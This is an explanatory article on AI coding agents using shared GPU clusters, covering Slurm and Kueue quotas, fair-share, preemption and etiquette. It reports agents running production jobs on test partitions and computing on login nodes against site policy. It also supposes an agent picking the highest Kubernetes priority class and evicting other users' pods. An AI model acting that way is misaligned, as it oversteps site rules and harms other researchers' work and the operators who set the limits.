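# AI agents on shared GPU clusters: quotas, fair-share scheduling and idle GPUs

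## Shared clusters and the agents that use them

A GPU cluster is a group of computers, linked by a fast network, that many people share to train and run machine-learning models. Its graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic. They cost too much for every researcher to own a rack of them, so a university, national laboratory or company buys hundreds or thousands, and a program called the scheduler decides which waiting job gets which machines, and when. Many university and laboratory clusters use an open-source scheduler called Slurm. Others run their work in containers managed by Kubernetes, with add-ons such as Kueue to schedule the GPU jobs.

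Some of the commands that reach these schedulers now come from AI agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. The harness is the program that connects the model to a terminal and controls which of its actions run. Claude Code and Codex are two common harnesses. In *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) logged activity on a large Harvard research cluster from July 7 to August 1, 2026. They found that 19.5% of the users they observed ran agents, and that those users accounted for more than half of the jobs and about two-fifths of the GPU-hours.

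There is much less evidence from inside AI companies. In June 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The figure doesn't show how Claude uses the company's GPU queue.

People who share a cluster with agents worry that the agents will flood the queue, hold GPUs without using them, get past per-user limits, or interfere with other people's jobs. Following one ordinary training job helps show what each of these would involve.

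### From login node to finished run

A researcher at Harvard who wants to train a small model on one GPU for 12 hours uses a cluster with about 2,000 GPUs and more than 1,740 compute nodes, the machines that run computations. She first connects to a login node, which is for editing files and submitting jobs. Many other people use it at the same time, so heavy computation doesn't belong there.

A user writes a short script that begins with a request: one GPU, eight processor cores, 64 GB of memory, 12 hours, a file for the output, and the name of a partition. The commands that start the training follow. The request and the work together make up a job. The *Quick Start User Guide* from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, defines a job only as an allocation of resources to a user for a specified time, regardless of what the user does with them.

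A partition is a named group of nodes with its own limits. *Running Jobs*, from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences Research Computing (FASRC), lists a partition called "gpu" on the cluster FASRC runs. It has 36 nodes with four Nvidia A100 GPUs each, 144 GPUs in all, and a maximum run time of three days. A smaller partition, "gpu_test", is for short trials and has a 12-hour limit and a cap of two jobs.

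The researcher submits her script with the command `sbatch`, which returns at once, so she can log out. Her job is now in the queue of jobs waiting for that partition, and its state is PENDING. Slurm ranks the waiting jobs. At Harvard, the ranking depends on how much each lab has used recently and how long the job has waited. Slurm also runs small jobs in gaps where they won't delay a bigger one. It saves a copy of the submission script when she submits it, but reads every other file from disk only when the job needs it. If she edits her training code while the job waits, the job runs the edited version instead of the one she had when she submitted it.

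When a GPU comes free and her job is next, Slurm reserves the GPU, the eight cores and the memory for it. This reservation is called an allocation, and the job's state changes to RUNNING. The training program writes its progress and errors to the log file, which she can read from the login node. Slurm marks the job COMPLETED if the script ends without an error and FAILED if it ends with one. If the script runs past its 12-hour limit, Slurm cancels it. In each case, the allocation ends and the GPU can go to someone else.

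### Why an idle GPU is still a taken GPU

Utilization is how much of the reserved hardware is doing work. Schedulers usually don't take it into account. Slurm records the researcher's GPU as taken from the moment her job starts, even if her program spends the first two hours preparing data on the CPUs. If the program hangs at hour three without crashing, the GPU stays taken until hour twelve, and another person's job that could have run in those nine hours stays in the queue. Zheng and colleagues similarly point out that when a job uses only part of a GPU, a scheduler that works from allocations can't detect the leftover capacity.

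Exclusive reservation is reasonable because a program that is idle now may need the whole GPU a minute later. Two programs on one GPU can also slow each other down, so sharing it safely requires some knowledge of how each behaves. One partial remedy is to cut a GPU into fixed slices, as FASRC does in gpu_test, where each A100 becomes two, but a job then reserves its slice just as exclusively. Operators can also let one job displace another. FASRC lends out idle nodes that belong to particular labs on the condition that the owner's job may kill the borrower's. But this happens only when the owner's job arrives, so until then a borrower can keep a GPU it isn't using.

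Idle time builds up most easily in interactive work. The command `salloc` takes the same kind of request as `sbatch` but typically opens a terminal on the reserved node. The allocation lasts until the user exits or the time runs out, even while the user is away. FASRC limits this idle time by ending such command-line sessions after an hour without input.

### Hard limits, written policy and courtesy

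Researchers share these machines under three kinds of rule: limits that software enforces, policy that the site has written down, and courtesy.

The hard limits are numbers in the scheduler's configuration. At Harvard one user may have at most 10,100 jobs in the system, and the partition for very large memory automatically rejects any job that asks for less than 1,000 GB. Such limits apply to the account, whether a person or an agent is using it. Purdue RCAC's *Best Practices & Limitations*, a guide for agent users from Purdue University's research computing centre, notes that quotas (limits on what a user or group may hold, submit or consume) and per-user permissions "still apply to an agent acting as you". An agent therefore cannot exceed a hard limit on its account, provided that someone has set the limit and set it correctly. A hard limit can still leave a great deal of room, since Harvard's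 would allow ten thousand jobs from one account.

Written policy covers what the software can't easily check. On gpu_test, for example, Slurm can count jobs, cores and hours but can't directly distinguish a test from a production run, so FASRC's guide restricts the partition to interactive work, testing and experimentation. An agent that runs production jobs there, two at a time, stays within every hard limit but breaks the policy. Zheng and colleagues report seeing agents run production work on test partitions and run computation directly on login nodes.

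Courtesy rules are looser still. *Slurm Overview*, from Virginia Tech's computing centre (ARC), asks people to request only what they need and to keep test sessions short. The University of Chicago's *Submitting Batch Jobs (Slurm Examples)* describes a researcher who wants to try 100 settings of a model and submits them as a job array, a set of near-identical jobs under one script. It advises a throttle of 20 jobs running at once, because otherwise the sweep could use up the researcher's whole job limit and flood the queue. The researcher chooses the throttle, which Slurm enforces if it is in the script, but Slurm also accepts scripts without one.

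An agent can break a cluster's policies and its norms of courtesy without ever having been given the rules, so some sites try to supply them. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs a cluster for AI safety research, keeps a shared file of Slurm rules and "GPU etiquette", and its *How to Set Up Claude Code on the Cluster (CCCCC)* shows users how to load the file into every Claude session. The University of Southern California's computing centre (USC CARC) has a similar file, which its *AI Coding Agents* describes as "guidance rather than a hard stop". A site can also turn a policy into a hard limit. MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL) bans agents from its Slurm login machine, and a script there kills any that try to run, according to its *Agentic Coding Best Practices*.

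A finding that agents stayed within their quotas mostly shows that the scheduler enforced those quotas. How agents behave when nothing stops them is more informative but harder to measure.

### How an agent runs an experiment

Suppose the researcher gives her project to an agent and asks it to find the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model) that gives the lowest error. The agent reads the training code, changes a setting, writes a job script and submits it with `sbatch`. It then either polls Slurm, repeatedly checking whether the job has changed state, or waits and checks later. When the job ends, or sometimes well before, the agent reads the log, decides what to change, and submits again.

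People usually open a file in an editor and work there for a while, whereas agents mostly read slices of files and change them with one-line commands. Zheng and colleagues found that for every 100 jobs submitted on the Harvard cluster, agents ran `head`, which prints the beginning of a file, about 176 times, compared with 4.4 times for people. They also found that after a job failed for lack of memory, agents resubmitted it with the same memory request only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. But agents tend not to retain what they learn from a failure, because a new session starts without the old one's context. Among agent users who had failures, 57% had at least one that recurred in the same way on a separate occasion, though there is no comparable figure for people.

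Editing a file for the next attempt while the first job is still queued is probably a worse problem for an agent than for a person. The first job may run the edited code, and the agent may then attribute the result to the original version. Keeping a separate copy of the files for each attempt avoids this.

Agents on shared clusters run under the user's own account. NERSC, a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre, tells its users that coding agents "have the same permissions that you do". Purdue RCAC's *Using AI Agents on Gilbreth*, which reproduces the instructions that agents read on that Purdue cluster, says that everything an agent does is attributable to the user and comes out of that user's budget. Harvard's FASRC also holds the account holder responsible. All members of a Harvard lab draw on one fair-share score, so heavy use by one person's agent lowers the priority of everyone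 in the lab.

Because an agent shares its user's account, the scheduler also records the user's name whether a person or an agent submitted the job. Zheng and colleagues therefore had to use processes on the login nodes to infer which it was. They counted a process as an agent's if it descended from a known harness, and as a person's if it descended from an interactive terminal with no agent above it. This method would probably miss agents running on a laptop or a compute node, so 19.5% may be an undercount.

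### One long allocation or many separate jobs

There are two basic ways for an agent to get at the GPUs, and they go wrong differently.

In one arrangement, the agent works inside a single long allocation. The user reserves a node with a GPU and starts the agent there, and the agent launches each training run directly. The job waits in the queue once, and after that every run starts immediately. The scheduler also has only one job to manage, however many runs take place inside it. But the GPU stays reserved while the agent reads, edits and reasons, or if the harness pauses late at night for approval to run a command and the user has gone to bed.

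In the other arrangement, the agent works from a machine without a GPU and submits each run as a separate batch job, a script that runs unattended. Each job occupies the GPU only while its script is running, but the agent has to queue for every run, and the scheduler has more jobs to place and more status checks to answer.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts of ten minutes each, with five minutes of reading and editing between them, and each wait in the queue lasts 20 minutes. These numbers are invented but plausible. With one allocation for all ten attempts, the agent finishes in 2 hours 45 minutes, including the first wait, and holds the GPU for 145 minutes, 45 of them idle. Submitting each attempt as a separate job reduces the time it holds a GPU to 100 minutes, but the work then takes 5 hours 45 minutes. An agent or user in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer the long allocation.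 That reason gets stronger as the queue gets longer, which is also when an idle GPU does the most harm to other people.

Operators generally encourage users to run GPU work in jobs separate from the agent. MIT CSAIL recommends running the agent on a laptop in almost every case and using the cluster only for the jobs. *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, suggests a compromise in which the agent gets a small allocation of its own, with four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and no GPU, and requests a GPU only when it has GPU code to run. The language model usually runs on the provider's servers, so the agent needs very little hardware on the cluster.

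However, separate jobs can also waste GPUs. An agent that misreads an error can resubmit the same broken job repeatedly, each time with a new allocation. Purdue RCAC warns that such a loop can use up a user's compute budget in hours.

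## How schedulers divide GPUs: quotas, fair-share, priority and preemption

Operators of a shared cluster can set quotas that cap what each user holds or submits, or they can accept almost any request and use fair-share scheduling to move heavy users further back in the queue. Many sites do both, and some also use preemption, which lets urgent jobs displace running ones. Each rule is based on a specific measure, such as GPU-hours or waiting jobs, and an agent can do a great deal of anything that isn't measured.

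### How Slurm ranks waiting jobs

Slurm gives each waiting job a number called its priority, and jobs with higher numbers generally start first. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* defines the number as a weighted sum, with these main terms:

`priority = W_age × age + W_fair × fair-share + W_size × size + W_part × partition + W_qos × QOS`

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the cluster's operator chooses the weights (the W terms). The age factor rises while a job waits and by default reaches 1 after seven days. The fair-share factor is higher for people whose lab has used little of the cluster recently. The size factor is higher for jobs that request more nodes or processors, unless the operator reverses it. The partition and QOS factors come from ranks the operator assigns.

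A QOS (quality of service) is Slurm's label for a class of jobs with its own priority and limits. SchedMD's *Quality of Service (QOS)* explains that users request a QOS when they submit a job, and the request works only if the operator has given them permission. The full priority formula also has some smaller terms, including a "nice" value that users can set to lower the priority of their own jobs, though only privileged users can use it to raise a job's priority.

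A job's priority depends heavily on the weights. SchedMD's sample configuration gives fair-share a weight of 10,000, age, size and partition 1,000 each, and QOS zero. With those weights, a job that has waited the maximum time Slurm counts gains 1,000 points, as much as it would from a fair-share factor 0.1 higher. UMIACS, the University of Maryland's institute for advanced computer studies, instead gives the most weight to partition, followed by fair-share.

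Slurm first considers jobs that can preempt others (displace them while they run), then jobs with an advance reservation, then jobs in higher-tier partitions. It compares priorities only among jobs that tie on all three criteria.

### Fair-share, and why labmates pay

Fair-share compares what a group has used with what the operator has promised it. The older of Slurm's two methods, which SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* sets out, uses this formula:

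`F = 2^(−U/S)`

S is the fraction of the cluster that the group is due, and U is the group's fraction of all recent use. The factor is 1 for a group that has used nothing and 0.5 for one that has used exactly the share it is due, and it falls towards 0 as use grows.

Suppose labs A and B are each entitled to half of a cluster, and an agent in lab A has run enough jobs to bring the lab to 80% of recent use. Lab A's fair-share factor is 2^(−0.8/0.5), or 0.33, and lab B's is 2^(−0.2/0.5), or 0.76. With the sample weights above, B's jobs start about 4,300 points ahead. A's jobs can gain at most 1,000 points by waiting, so while both labs keep jobs in the queue, A's will stay behind B's until the balance of recent use changes.

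The effect on individual people takes one more step. Slurm doesn't score a user on her own use alone, because then a lab could keep its priority high by spreading its work over many members. It uses an "effective usage" that mixes in the lab's total:

`U_effective = U_user + (U_lab − U_user) × (user's shares ÷ all members' shares)`

If lab A has four members with equal shares, each is due 12.5% of the cluster. A member who has run nothing still has an effective usage of 0.8 × 1/4, or 20%, so her factor is 2^(−0.2/0.125), or about 0.33, the same as the lab's. The agent's owner, who did all the computing, gets about 0.01. The owner therefore has the lowest priority in the lab, but the three members who haven't run any jobs also fall well behind most of lab B.

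A's idle members don't necessarily rank behind everyone in lab B. If one member of B accounted for all of B's 20% of usage, her factor would also be 0.33, and she would tie with A's idle members even though her lab is well under its share.

Fair Tree, the default method since Slurm version 19.05, prevents that tie. SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* describes how Slurm ranks labs before it ranks the people in them. Slurm computes each lab's ratio of share to usage, S/U, which is above 1 for a lab that has used less than its share. Lab A's ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and lab B's is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Every member of B therefore ranks ahead of every member of A, regardless of individual usage. Slurm then applies the same ratio within each lab to rank its members.

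Under Fair Tree, a user's fair-share factor is their rank from the bottom divided by the number of users. With four people in each lab and no ties, B's members get 1.0, 0.875, 0.75 and 0.625, and A's get 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, with the agent's owner last. Because the factor is based on rank, it doesn't reflect how far lab A exceeded its share. If A had used 51% of the cluster instead of 80%, all of B's members would still rank above A's, although A would need much less time to recover.

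Operators can also switch off the individual part of the calculation, so that all members of a lab have the same fair-share factor. This has the same effect as Harvard's single score per lab. The agent's jobs then lower its owner's priority no more than they lower her colleagues'.

### How long the penalty lasts

Slurm discounts past use with a half-life of seven days by default, so 1,000 GPU-hours used a week ago count as 500 today and will count as 250 a week from now.

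Suppose the cluster is full when lab A's agent stops, lab A runs nothing else, and lab B takes over the whole cluster. After one half-life, A's old use counts for half as much, and B's new use has made up the difference. A's share of recent use has fallen from 80% to 40%, and its classic factor has risen from 0.33 to 0.57. B's factor has dropped to 0.44. The labs change places earlier, after about 4.7 days, when each accounts for half of recent use.

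This recovery depends on somebody else using the machine. If neither lab ran anything, both labs' recorded use would shrink at the same rate, and A would still account for 80% of the total.

Sites choose different half-lives. The University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Job Scheduling & Priority Policy* sets a half-life of two days, at which lab A would draw level in about 33 hours. In SchedMD's *User wise Fairshare configuration* (2025), a support exchange with one site, an engineer calculated that a one-day half-life removes 96.9% of an idle user's past use in five days. A short half-life helps the labmates of someone whose agent ran out of control over a weekend. But it also weakens the penalty, because a lab can overuse the cluster every weekend and have most of its priority back by midweek.

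An operator can turn off the decay and reset everyone's recorded use on a schedule, such as the first of each month. Combined with hard limits on total use, this works more like a monthly budget.

### What counts as use

By default, Slurm measures use in processor time, meaning the number of allocated CPU cores multiplied by the seconds the job held them. GPUs count only if the operator gives them a billing weight. Under the default setting, a job with one core and eight GPUs lowers its lab's priority as much as an equally long job with one core and no GPU.

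Sites with GPUs therefore have good reason to set the weights. Arizona State University converts all usage into core-hours, counting an Nvidia A100 GPU as 25 cores and every 4 GiB of memory as one, according to ASU Research Computing's *Slurm Fairshare Score*. The single-GPU training job described earlier, with eight cores and 64 GB of memory, would count as about 49 core-hours per hour (8 for the cores, 16 for the memory and 25 for the GPU). HPC Wiki's *Fair-Share Scheduling in Heterogeneous Clusters (Admin Guide)* describes a simpler scheme that multiplies the number of allocated GPUs by the time in seconds.

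Charging for memory is useful because a job can block a node without taking its GPUs. SchedMD gives the example of a job that requests one core and all 64 GB of memory on a 16-core node. If Slurm bills only for processors, it charges the job for one core, even though no other job can use the remaining fifteen.

Arizona State's formula and the HPC Wiki's both charge for reserved hardware regardless of how busy it is, so they charge the full rate for idle GPUs. In the earlier example of an agent that makes ten attempts, Arizona State would charge the lab about 118 core-hours for one long allocation and about 82 for ten separate jobs. The 45% higher charge for the same results gives the lab's members some reason to care about idle time, provided that they look at their score and know what lowered it.

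### Backfill

Running jobs strictly in order of priority would leave many GPUs idle. Suppose the job at the head of the queue needs four nodes, but one is free and the other three are busy for another six hours. If Slurm held back every other job until that one could start, the free node would sit idle for six hours.

Slurm fills such gaps through backfill, which SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide* describes. Slurm uses the time limits of running jobs to work out when each node will come free, then goes through the waiting jobs in order of priority. If a job can start now without delaying the expected start of any higher-priority job, Slurm starts it. Otherwise, Slurm reserves nodes for it at a later time.

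In the example, a one-node job with a five-hour limit can start at once on the free node, but one with a 12-hour limit can't, even if it would finish in 20 minutes, because Slurm plans using only the limit. People who request the maximum time to be safe therefore often wait longer. They also make planning less accurate for others, because Slurm schedules as if their nodes will come free much later than they will.

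Backfill weakens fair-share. Lab A's jobs rank behind lab B's, but A's agent could keep running one-hour trial jobs in gaps that B's larger jobs can't use. By Slurm's estimates, these trial jobs don't delay any higher-priority job already in the queue, but they can delay one submitted ten minutes later, while the gap is occupied.

According to the December 2023 version of SchedMD's guide, backfill runs every 30 seconds by default and considers up to 100 jobs each time. If one user's jobs occupy the top 100 places in the queue, backfill doesn't reach a short job further down during that cycle, even if the job would fit. Operators can raise the 100-job limit and separately cap how many jobs backfill starts for any one user per cycle.

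### Hard limits in Slurm

Fair-share never blocks users outright, so a lab far over its share can still run jobs whenever the machine would otherwise be idle. To block a user, an operator needs a hard limit, which can be attached to a user, a lab, a QOS or a whole cluster, according to SchedMD's *Resource Limits*. Slurm's behavior when someone reaches a limit varies a good deal from one limit to another.

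| Slurm setting | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| `MaxTRESPerUser`, set for GPUs | GPUs held by one user's running jobs | Slurm accepts further jobs and keeps them waiting |
| `MaxJobsPerUser` | One user's running jobs | Slurm accepts further jobs and keeps them waiting |
| `MaxSubmitJobsPerUser` | One user's running and waiting jobs together | Slurm refuses new submissions |
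| `MaxJobsAccruePerUser` | One user's waiting jobs that gain priority with age | Further jobs wait without gaining priority |
| `GrpTRESMins`, set for GPUs | GPU-minutes used by a whole group, past and present | Slurm kills the group's running GPU jobs and starts no more |
| `GrpTRESRunMins`, set for GPUs | GPU-minutes that the group's running jobs have claimed through their time limits | New jobs wait until others finish |

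Capping each user's GPUs doesn't keep the queue short. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *Limits enforced by the Slurm Scheduler* states that per-user resource limits apply to running jobs, and that Slurm accepts further submissions after a user reaches the limit. A user allowed eight GPUs could therefore have eight jobs running and thousands waiting, unless the cluster also caps submitted jobs.

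The limit on jobs that gain priority with age reduces the advantage users get from submitting many jobs early. Without it, if a user submits 1,000 jobs on Monday, all 1,000 gain priority as they wait, and on Friday they have an advantage over a job that a colleague submits that day. With a limit of ten, she can still submit all 1,000, but 990 of them gain no age priority until earlier ones leave the queue.

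A limit on total GPU-minutes works as a budget. By default, the past use that counts towards it decays with the same half-life as fair-share, so the budget slowly refills. An operator can create a QOS without that decay, so that the budget doesn't refill. With the "safe" setting on, Slurm starts a job only if the remaining budget covers the whole job. Without it, Slurm will start a job that the remaining budget can't cover and kill it when the budget runs out.

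At Chicago, one user can have 24 jobs running and 200 submitted under the default QOS. Chicago also limits how many waiting jobs gain priority, to stop users from flooding the queue, but the number isn't in its published policy. Harvard caps each user at 10,100 jobs, about fifty times Chicago's limit on submitted jobs.

An operator can easily believe that a Slurm limit is in force when it isn't. By default, Slurm doesn't enforce the limits stored in its accounting database, so someone has to turn enforcement on. When the same limit is set in several places, Slurm applies the first it finds in a fixed order instead of the strictest. In SchedMD's example, a user whom an administrator has limited to four running jobs can run 20 because a QOS attached to the partition allows it.

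Limits on specific GPU models leave another gap. An operator might limit each user to one "tesla" GPU. If a user requests two GPUs without naming a model, Slurm doesn't apply the limit and may allocate two teslas. A person or an agent can therefore exceed the limit by accident, perhaps by following an example script that leaves out the model name, and get no error message. SchedMD calls this a design limitation and suggests a short script that rejects any request that doesn't name a model.

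### Borrowing unused quota: Kueue at Runway

Fixed quotas can waste GPUs. If a team has a quota of 80 GPUs and is using 50, the other 30 sit idle while people on other teams wait.

Kubernetes' built-in quota caps what the pods (small groups of containers) in one team's section of the cluster can request. Kubernetes rejects pods beyond the cap instead of queuing them, and it has no way to lend one team's unused quota to another. Kueue adds a queue and lending. It holds each job until there is enough quota, and then Kubernetes' own scheduler finds machines for the job's pods.

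In Kueue, each team has a queue with a nominal quota, which is the amount it owns. Operators can group queues into a cohort so that teams can borrow each other's unused quota. According to Kueue's *Cluster Queue*, a job that doesn't fit in its own queue's unused quota can still start if the cohort has enough unused quota and the queue stays within its borrowing limit.

*No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) describes a cluster at Runway, a company that trains video-generation models. Important teams and projects have reserved queues with a borrowing limit of zero, so they can lend GPUs but not borrow them. Everyone else's work goes into a shared default queue, which has very few GPUs of its own but can borrow whatever the reserved queues aren't using. In the paper's example, team A has reserved 80 GPUs and uses 64, team B has reserved 40 and uses 24, and team C has reserved 32 and uses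 none. The default queue can run experiments on the 64 idle GPUs.

When team C wants its GPUs back, Kueue stops jobs in the default queue, starting with those of the lowest priority and, among jobs of equal priority, those that have run for the shortest time. Once that has freed enough quota, it admits team C's job. Kueue's documentation gives much the same order, with borrowers first, then low priority, then the most recently admitted. Stopping the newest jobs presumably wastes the least work, but it also means that, at equal priority, Kueue will stop a job that started useful work an hour ago before one that has held a GPU idle for two days.

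Team C doesn't get its GPUs immediately. Kafonek and Dorsey report a gap of 20 to 30 minutes between the start of preemption and the start of the reserved job, because programs need time to shut down and displacing one job can displace others. They also found that Kueue tracks quotas rather than the actual hardware, so if the quotas add up to more GPUs than exist, it admits jobs that then can't be placed on a machine. Runway now automatically blocks any configuration change that would push the quotas above the number of GPUs.

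The company says that the system raised GPU utilization by more than 20 percentage points and that its utilization is about twice the industry norm, but Kafonek and Dorsey don't explain how they measured utilization or which norm they used for comparison. The mechanism would help with GPUs that nobody has reserved, but it can't free a GPU that a running job holds without using. Kafonek and Dorsey write from inside an AI company but don't mention AI agents, so they provide no evidence about how agents use its cluster.

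### Preemption at Chicago

Preemption means stopping or suspending a running job so that another can use its resources. Slurm disables preemption by default, and some sites leave it off, including the cluster described in TU Delft's *Priorities, Partitions, Quality of Service & Reservations*. SchedMD's *Preemption* lists three main ways Slurm can handle a displaced job: cancel it, put it back in the queue, or suspend it and resume it later. A suspended job stays in the node's memory.

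The operator also decides which jobs can displace which. At the German research centre DESY, jobs in partitions that belong to particular groups displace jobs in the general partitions. Chicago uses three QOS tiers instead:

| Chicago tier | Fair-share cost | Jobs per user | Longest run | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general (the default) | 1× | 24 running, 200 submitted | 12 hours on the general partition | interactive jobs can displace it |
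| protected | 4× | 1 | 2 hours | none either way |
| interactive | 8× | 1 | 4 hours | can displace general jobs |

The University of Chicago's guide to batch jobs follows a 12-hour training run that someone submits at 6 p.m. before going home:

1. At 11:47 p.m., someone else asks for an interactive session, no GPU is free, and Slurm picks the training job to make room. The job has run for more than five minutes, so it has no further protection.
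2. Slurm sends the job a warning signal, which gives it a grace period of five minutes.
3. The training program catches the signal, finishes its current step and saves a checkpoint, a file with the state of the model and the training process. It then exits with a code that asks Slurm to queue the job again.
4. At 11:52 p.m., Slurm kills the job if it is still running.
5. Later in the night a GPU comes free. Slurm starts the job again under the same number, and the script finds the checkpoint and continues from there.

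All of this works while the owner is asleep, but only if her code handles the signal. If it doesn't, the job restarts from the beginning and she loses nearly six hours of training. Fair-share counts GPU time against her lab even if the results are lost, so it will normally count those hours twice.

Chicago's two pages conflict on step 5. The policy describes requeueing as automatic, but the guide says a job without the `--requeue` option won't go back in the queue. According to SchedMD, Slurm requeues a preempted job if the job has that option or the operator has made requeueing the default. Otherwise, Slurm cancels the job. Adding the option is therefore the safe choice for both people and agents.

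Grace periods also differ from site to site. Slurm's default is zero, while the University of Pittsburgh gives programs 30 seconds to write a last checkpoint (Pitt CRC, *Preemptible Partitions*). That may be too short for a large model, so the university advises saving checkpoints regularly instead of relying on the grace period.

When backfill preempts a job, Slurm reserves the whole node for the preempting job during that scheduling cycle, even if that job requested only one GPU.

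Preemption doesn't free idle GPUs in Chicago's top tier, the interactive tier, because no other job can displace a session there. The tier also has no cap on GPUs, so a user could take eight for four hours and leave them idle. The deterrent is that those 32 GPU-hours lower the user's priority as much as 256 GPU-hours in the general tier. Chicago's policy reserves the interactive tier for work with a person at the terminal, but neither the session limit nor the priority penalty depends on whether anyone is there.

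### Who may claim a high priority

A scheduler that lets important jobs displace others needs to limit who can mark a job as important. Slurm does this by default, because users can't raise their own priority with the nice value and can request only a QOS that the operator has granted them.

Kubernetes gives users more control over priority. An administrator defines priority classes, which rank workloads, and a user names one when creating a pod. If the pod doesn't fit anywhere, Kubernetes tries to evict lower-priority pods to make room. Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption* warns that on a cluster with untrusted users, a malicious user could create pods at the highest priorities, which would evict other people's pods or keep them from starting. It recommends that an administrator add a quota to restrict who may use the high-priority classes.

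An impatient user could cause the same harm as the malicious one in the warning. On a cluster without the restriction, a user whose job is stuck can look up the available priority classes and pick the highest, and so can an agent told to get the job running. Kubernetes treats the request as valid, and the evicted users might see only that their pods had stopped.

Clusters that run Kueue have two separate priority systems to protect. At Runway, Kueue's priority affects which jobs get quota first and which jobs Kueue stops when an owner reclaims GPUs. The Kubernetes priority class determines which pods Kubernetes evicts when there isn't room for all of them. Runway gives pods from the default queue a class of −500 and pods from reserved queues a class of 0, so borrowers have lower priority in both systems. If a default-queue user could set her own class to 0, she would still be at a disadvantage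 in Kueue, but Kubernetes would no longer evict her pods to make room for a reserved team's.

### What these rules charge for

Fair-share scheduling measures a lab's usage as hardware allocated multiplied by time held, so idle GPUs count too. An agent that holds a GPU overnight while waiting for approval to run a command adds as much to its lab's usage as one that trains on it all night. That usage lowers the priority of the lab's later jobs but doesn't free the GPU that night, and a lab with no more jobs to run that week won't notice the penalty.

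Almost everything else an agent does with a scheduler uses little or no GPU time. A job that its owner withdraws after three days in the queue has never held a GPU. A job that crashes after 30 seconds holds its GPUs for only those 30 seconds. A status check isn't a job, and none of the limits in SchedMD's *Resource Limits* counts status checks.

Chicago's caps of 24 running and 200 submitted jobs limit how many jobs a user has in the system at once, not how many they submit per hour. Suppose one user runs 24 single-GPU jobs in parallel for an hour, while another runs 24 at a time that each fail after 30 seconds and are replaced immediately. The second user gets through 2,880 jobs in the hour, but both users stay within the caps, and fair-share counts 24 GPU-hours for each.

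The two users place very different loads on the scheduler. Slurm attempts a quick round of scheduling at events such as a job's submission or completion, and by default it considers up to 100 waiting jobs each time, according to SchedMD's guide. The first user causes 48 such events and the second causes 5,760. Operators can reduce the load by telling Slurm not to try to schedule each job as it arrives, but the extra load still doesn't count against the second user.

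## The unwritten rules human researchers follow

The scheduler doesn't record many of the ways users affect one another, so operators ask people to be considerate. Many operators now publish these requests on web pages about good conduct, so the rules are only partly unwritten. They are still courtesies, because Slurm will usually start a job whether or not its owner has followed them.

### The courtesies and the harm they prevent

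Cluster operators most often ask users to measure a job before scaling it up. The University of Virginia recommends a baseline run of no more than five minutes on one GPU to record the job's speed, its memory use and how busy the GPU is. Users should then request only what those measurements justify. Requesting more keeps hardware from people further back in the queue and usually makes the requester wait longer too.

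Requesting too many processor cores can also leave GPUs idle. *MLSC Cluster Etiquette*, from the Martinos Center, a biomedical imaging centre in Massachusetts, gives the example of a node with 32 cores and eight GPUs, where users should request at most four cores per GPU. Two jobs that each took one GPU and 16 cores would use all the cores and leave the other six GPUs idle. The University of Glasgow's *HPC Etiquette* suggests splitting jobs that need a GPU only at the end. If a script spends three hours preparing data and then trains a model, the user can submit the preparation job to a node without GPUs and tell Slurm to start the training job when the preparation job succeeds.

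People should also close interactive sessions when they finish. In Virginia Tech's *Your Responsibilities For Running Jobs on Compute Nodes*, a user reserves a node for 48 hours and walks away without giving it back, which wastes 41 of them. The University of Maryland's *Releasing GPUs Promptly* offers a one-line fix for people who start training from an editor that runs on the GPU node:

`python train.py; scancel $SLURM_JOB_ID`

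The second command ends the whole session, including the editor, as soon as the training stops. Because a semicolon joins the two commands, this happens even if the training crashes. With `&&`, the second command would run only if the training succeeded, so a crash would leave the GPU reserved and idle.

Users running large job arrays are expected to hold back when the cluster is busy. The Martinos Center lets people request GPUs freely when they are available but asks them to stay within about six to eight at peak times, and to end jobs that aren't crucial if the cluster fills up. An operator could set that number as a limit in Slurm, but Slurm has no means of identifying which jobs are crucial. The Israeli university Technion asks students not to overflow the queue even where no limit stops them. Each very short job also makes work for the scheduler, and Virginia Tech's *Acceptable Use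 Policy* tells users to bundle such jobs into larger ones. Case Western Reserve University tells users "Don't get greedy" and advises against submitting many jobs at once if they constantly open and close files, because such jobs can overload the shared file system and slow down people who aren't competing for the same nodes.

Test partitions are for tests, and using one for production presumably does harm because it takes up machines the operator set aside so that people could find a bug in minutes instead of waiting overnight. Virginia Tech only asks users in general terms to choose partitions correctly, while Harvard's restriction on its test partition, described earlier, is more explicit. Testing can also get in the way of production. LRZ, a supercomputing centre near Munich, asks people in its *Usage Policies* to test their programs on other systems first where they can, because its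 AI machines are few and not primarily meant for development.

Before a big run, a considerate user warns the people it will affect. *Good Citizenship*, from NCSA, the US supercomputing centre in Illinois, advises anyone about to fill a group's shared node to tell the group, so others can plan their own runs. The Martinos Center also asks people not to use substantial resources when they can't check their email.

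None of these centres explicitly forbids killing or altering a colleague's job, probably because account permissions normally prevent it. If a job looks abandoned, the Martinos Center considers it reasonable to email the owner and ask politely whether they are aware of it, since people do forget sessions. Glasgow wants users to report misuse to staff and doesn't tolerate harassment over cluster use. Killing a job because its GPU looks idle could interrupt a program that is loading data or saving three days of results.

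### What keeps people to them

Three universities document some of the pressure. Glasgow's administrators regularly delete processes that slow down the login node, and they usually email the owner. Under the University of Cape Town's *Policies and service conditions*, staff may contact people whose usage affects others. Virginia Tech can kill a job without notice, then issue warnings, suspend the account and inform the user's supervisor. None of the three reports how often staff take these steps or whether people behave better afterwards.

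Visibility probably matters too. On a typical Slurm cluster, anyone can list the queue and see whose jobs hold the GPUs, and the Martinos Center's advice to email a forgetful colleague depends on that. People who see their labmates regularly probably don't want their names beside 60 running jobs the week before a deadline. Both this and the wider claim that reputation restrains people are inferences.

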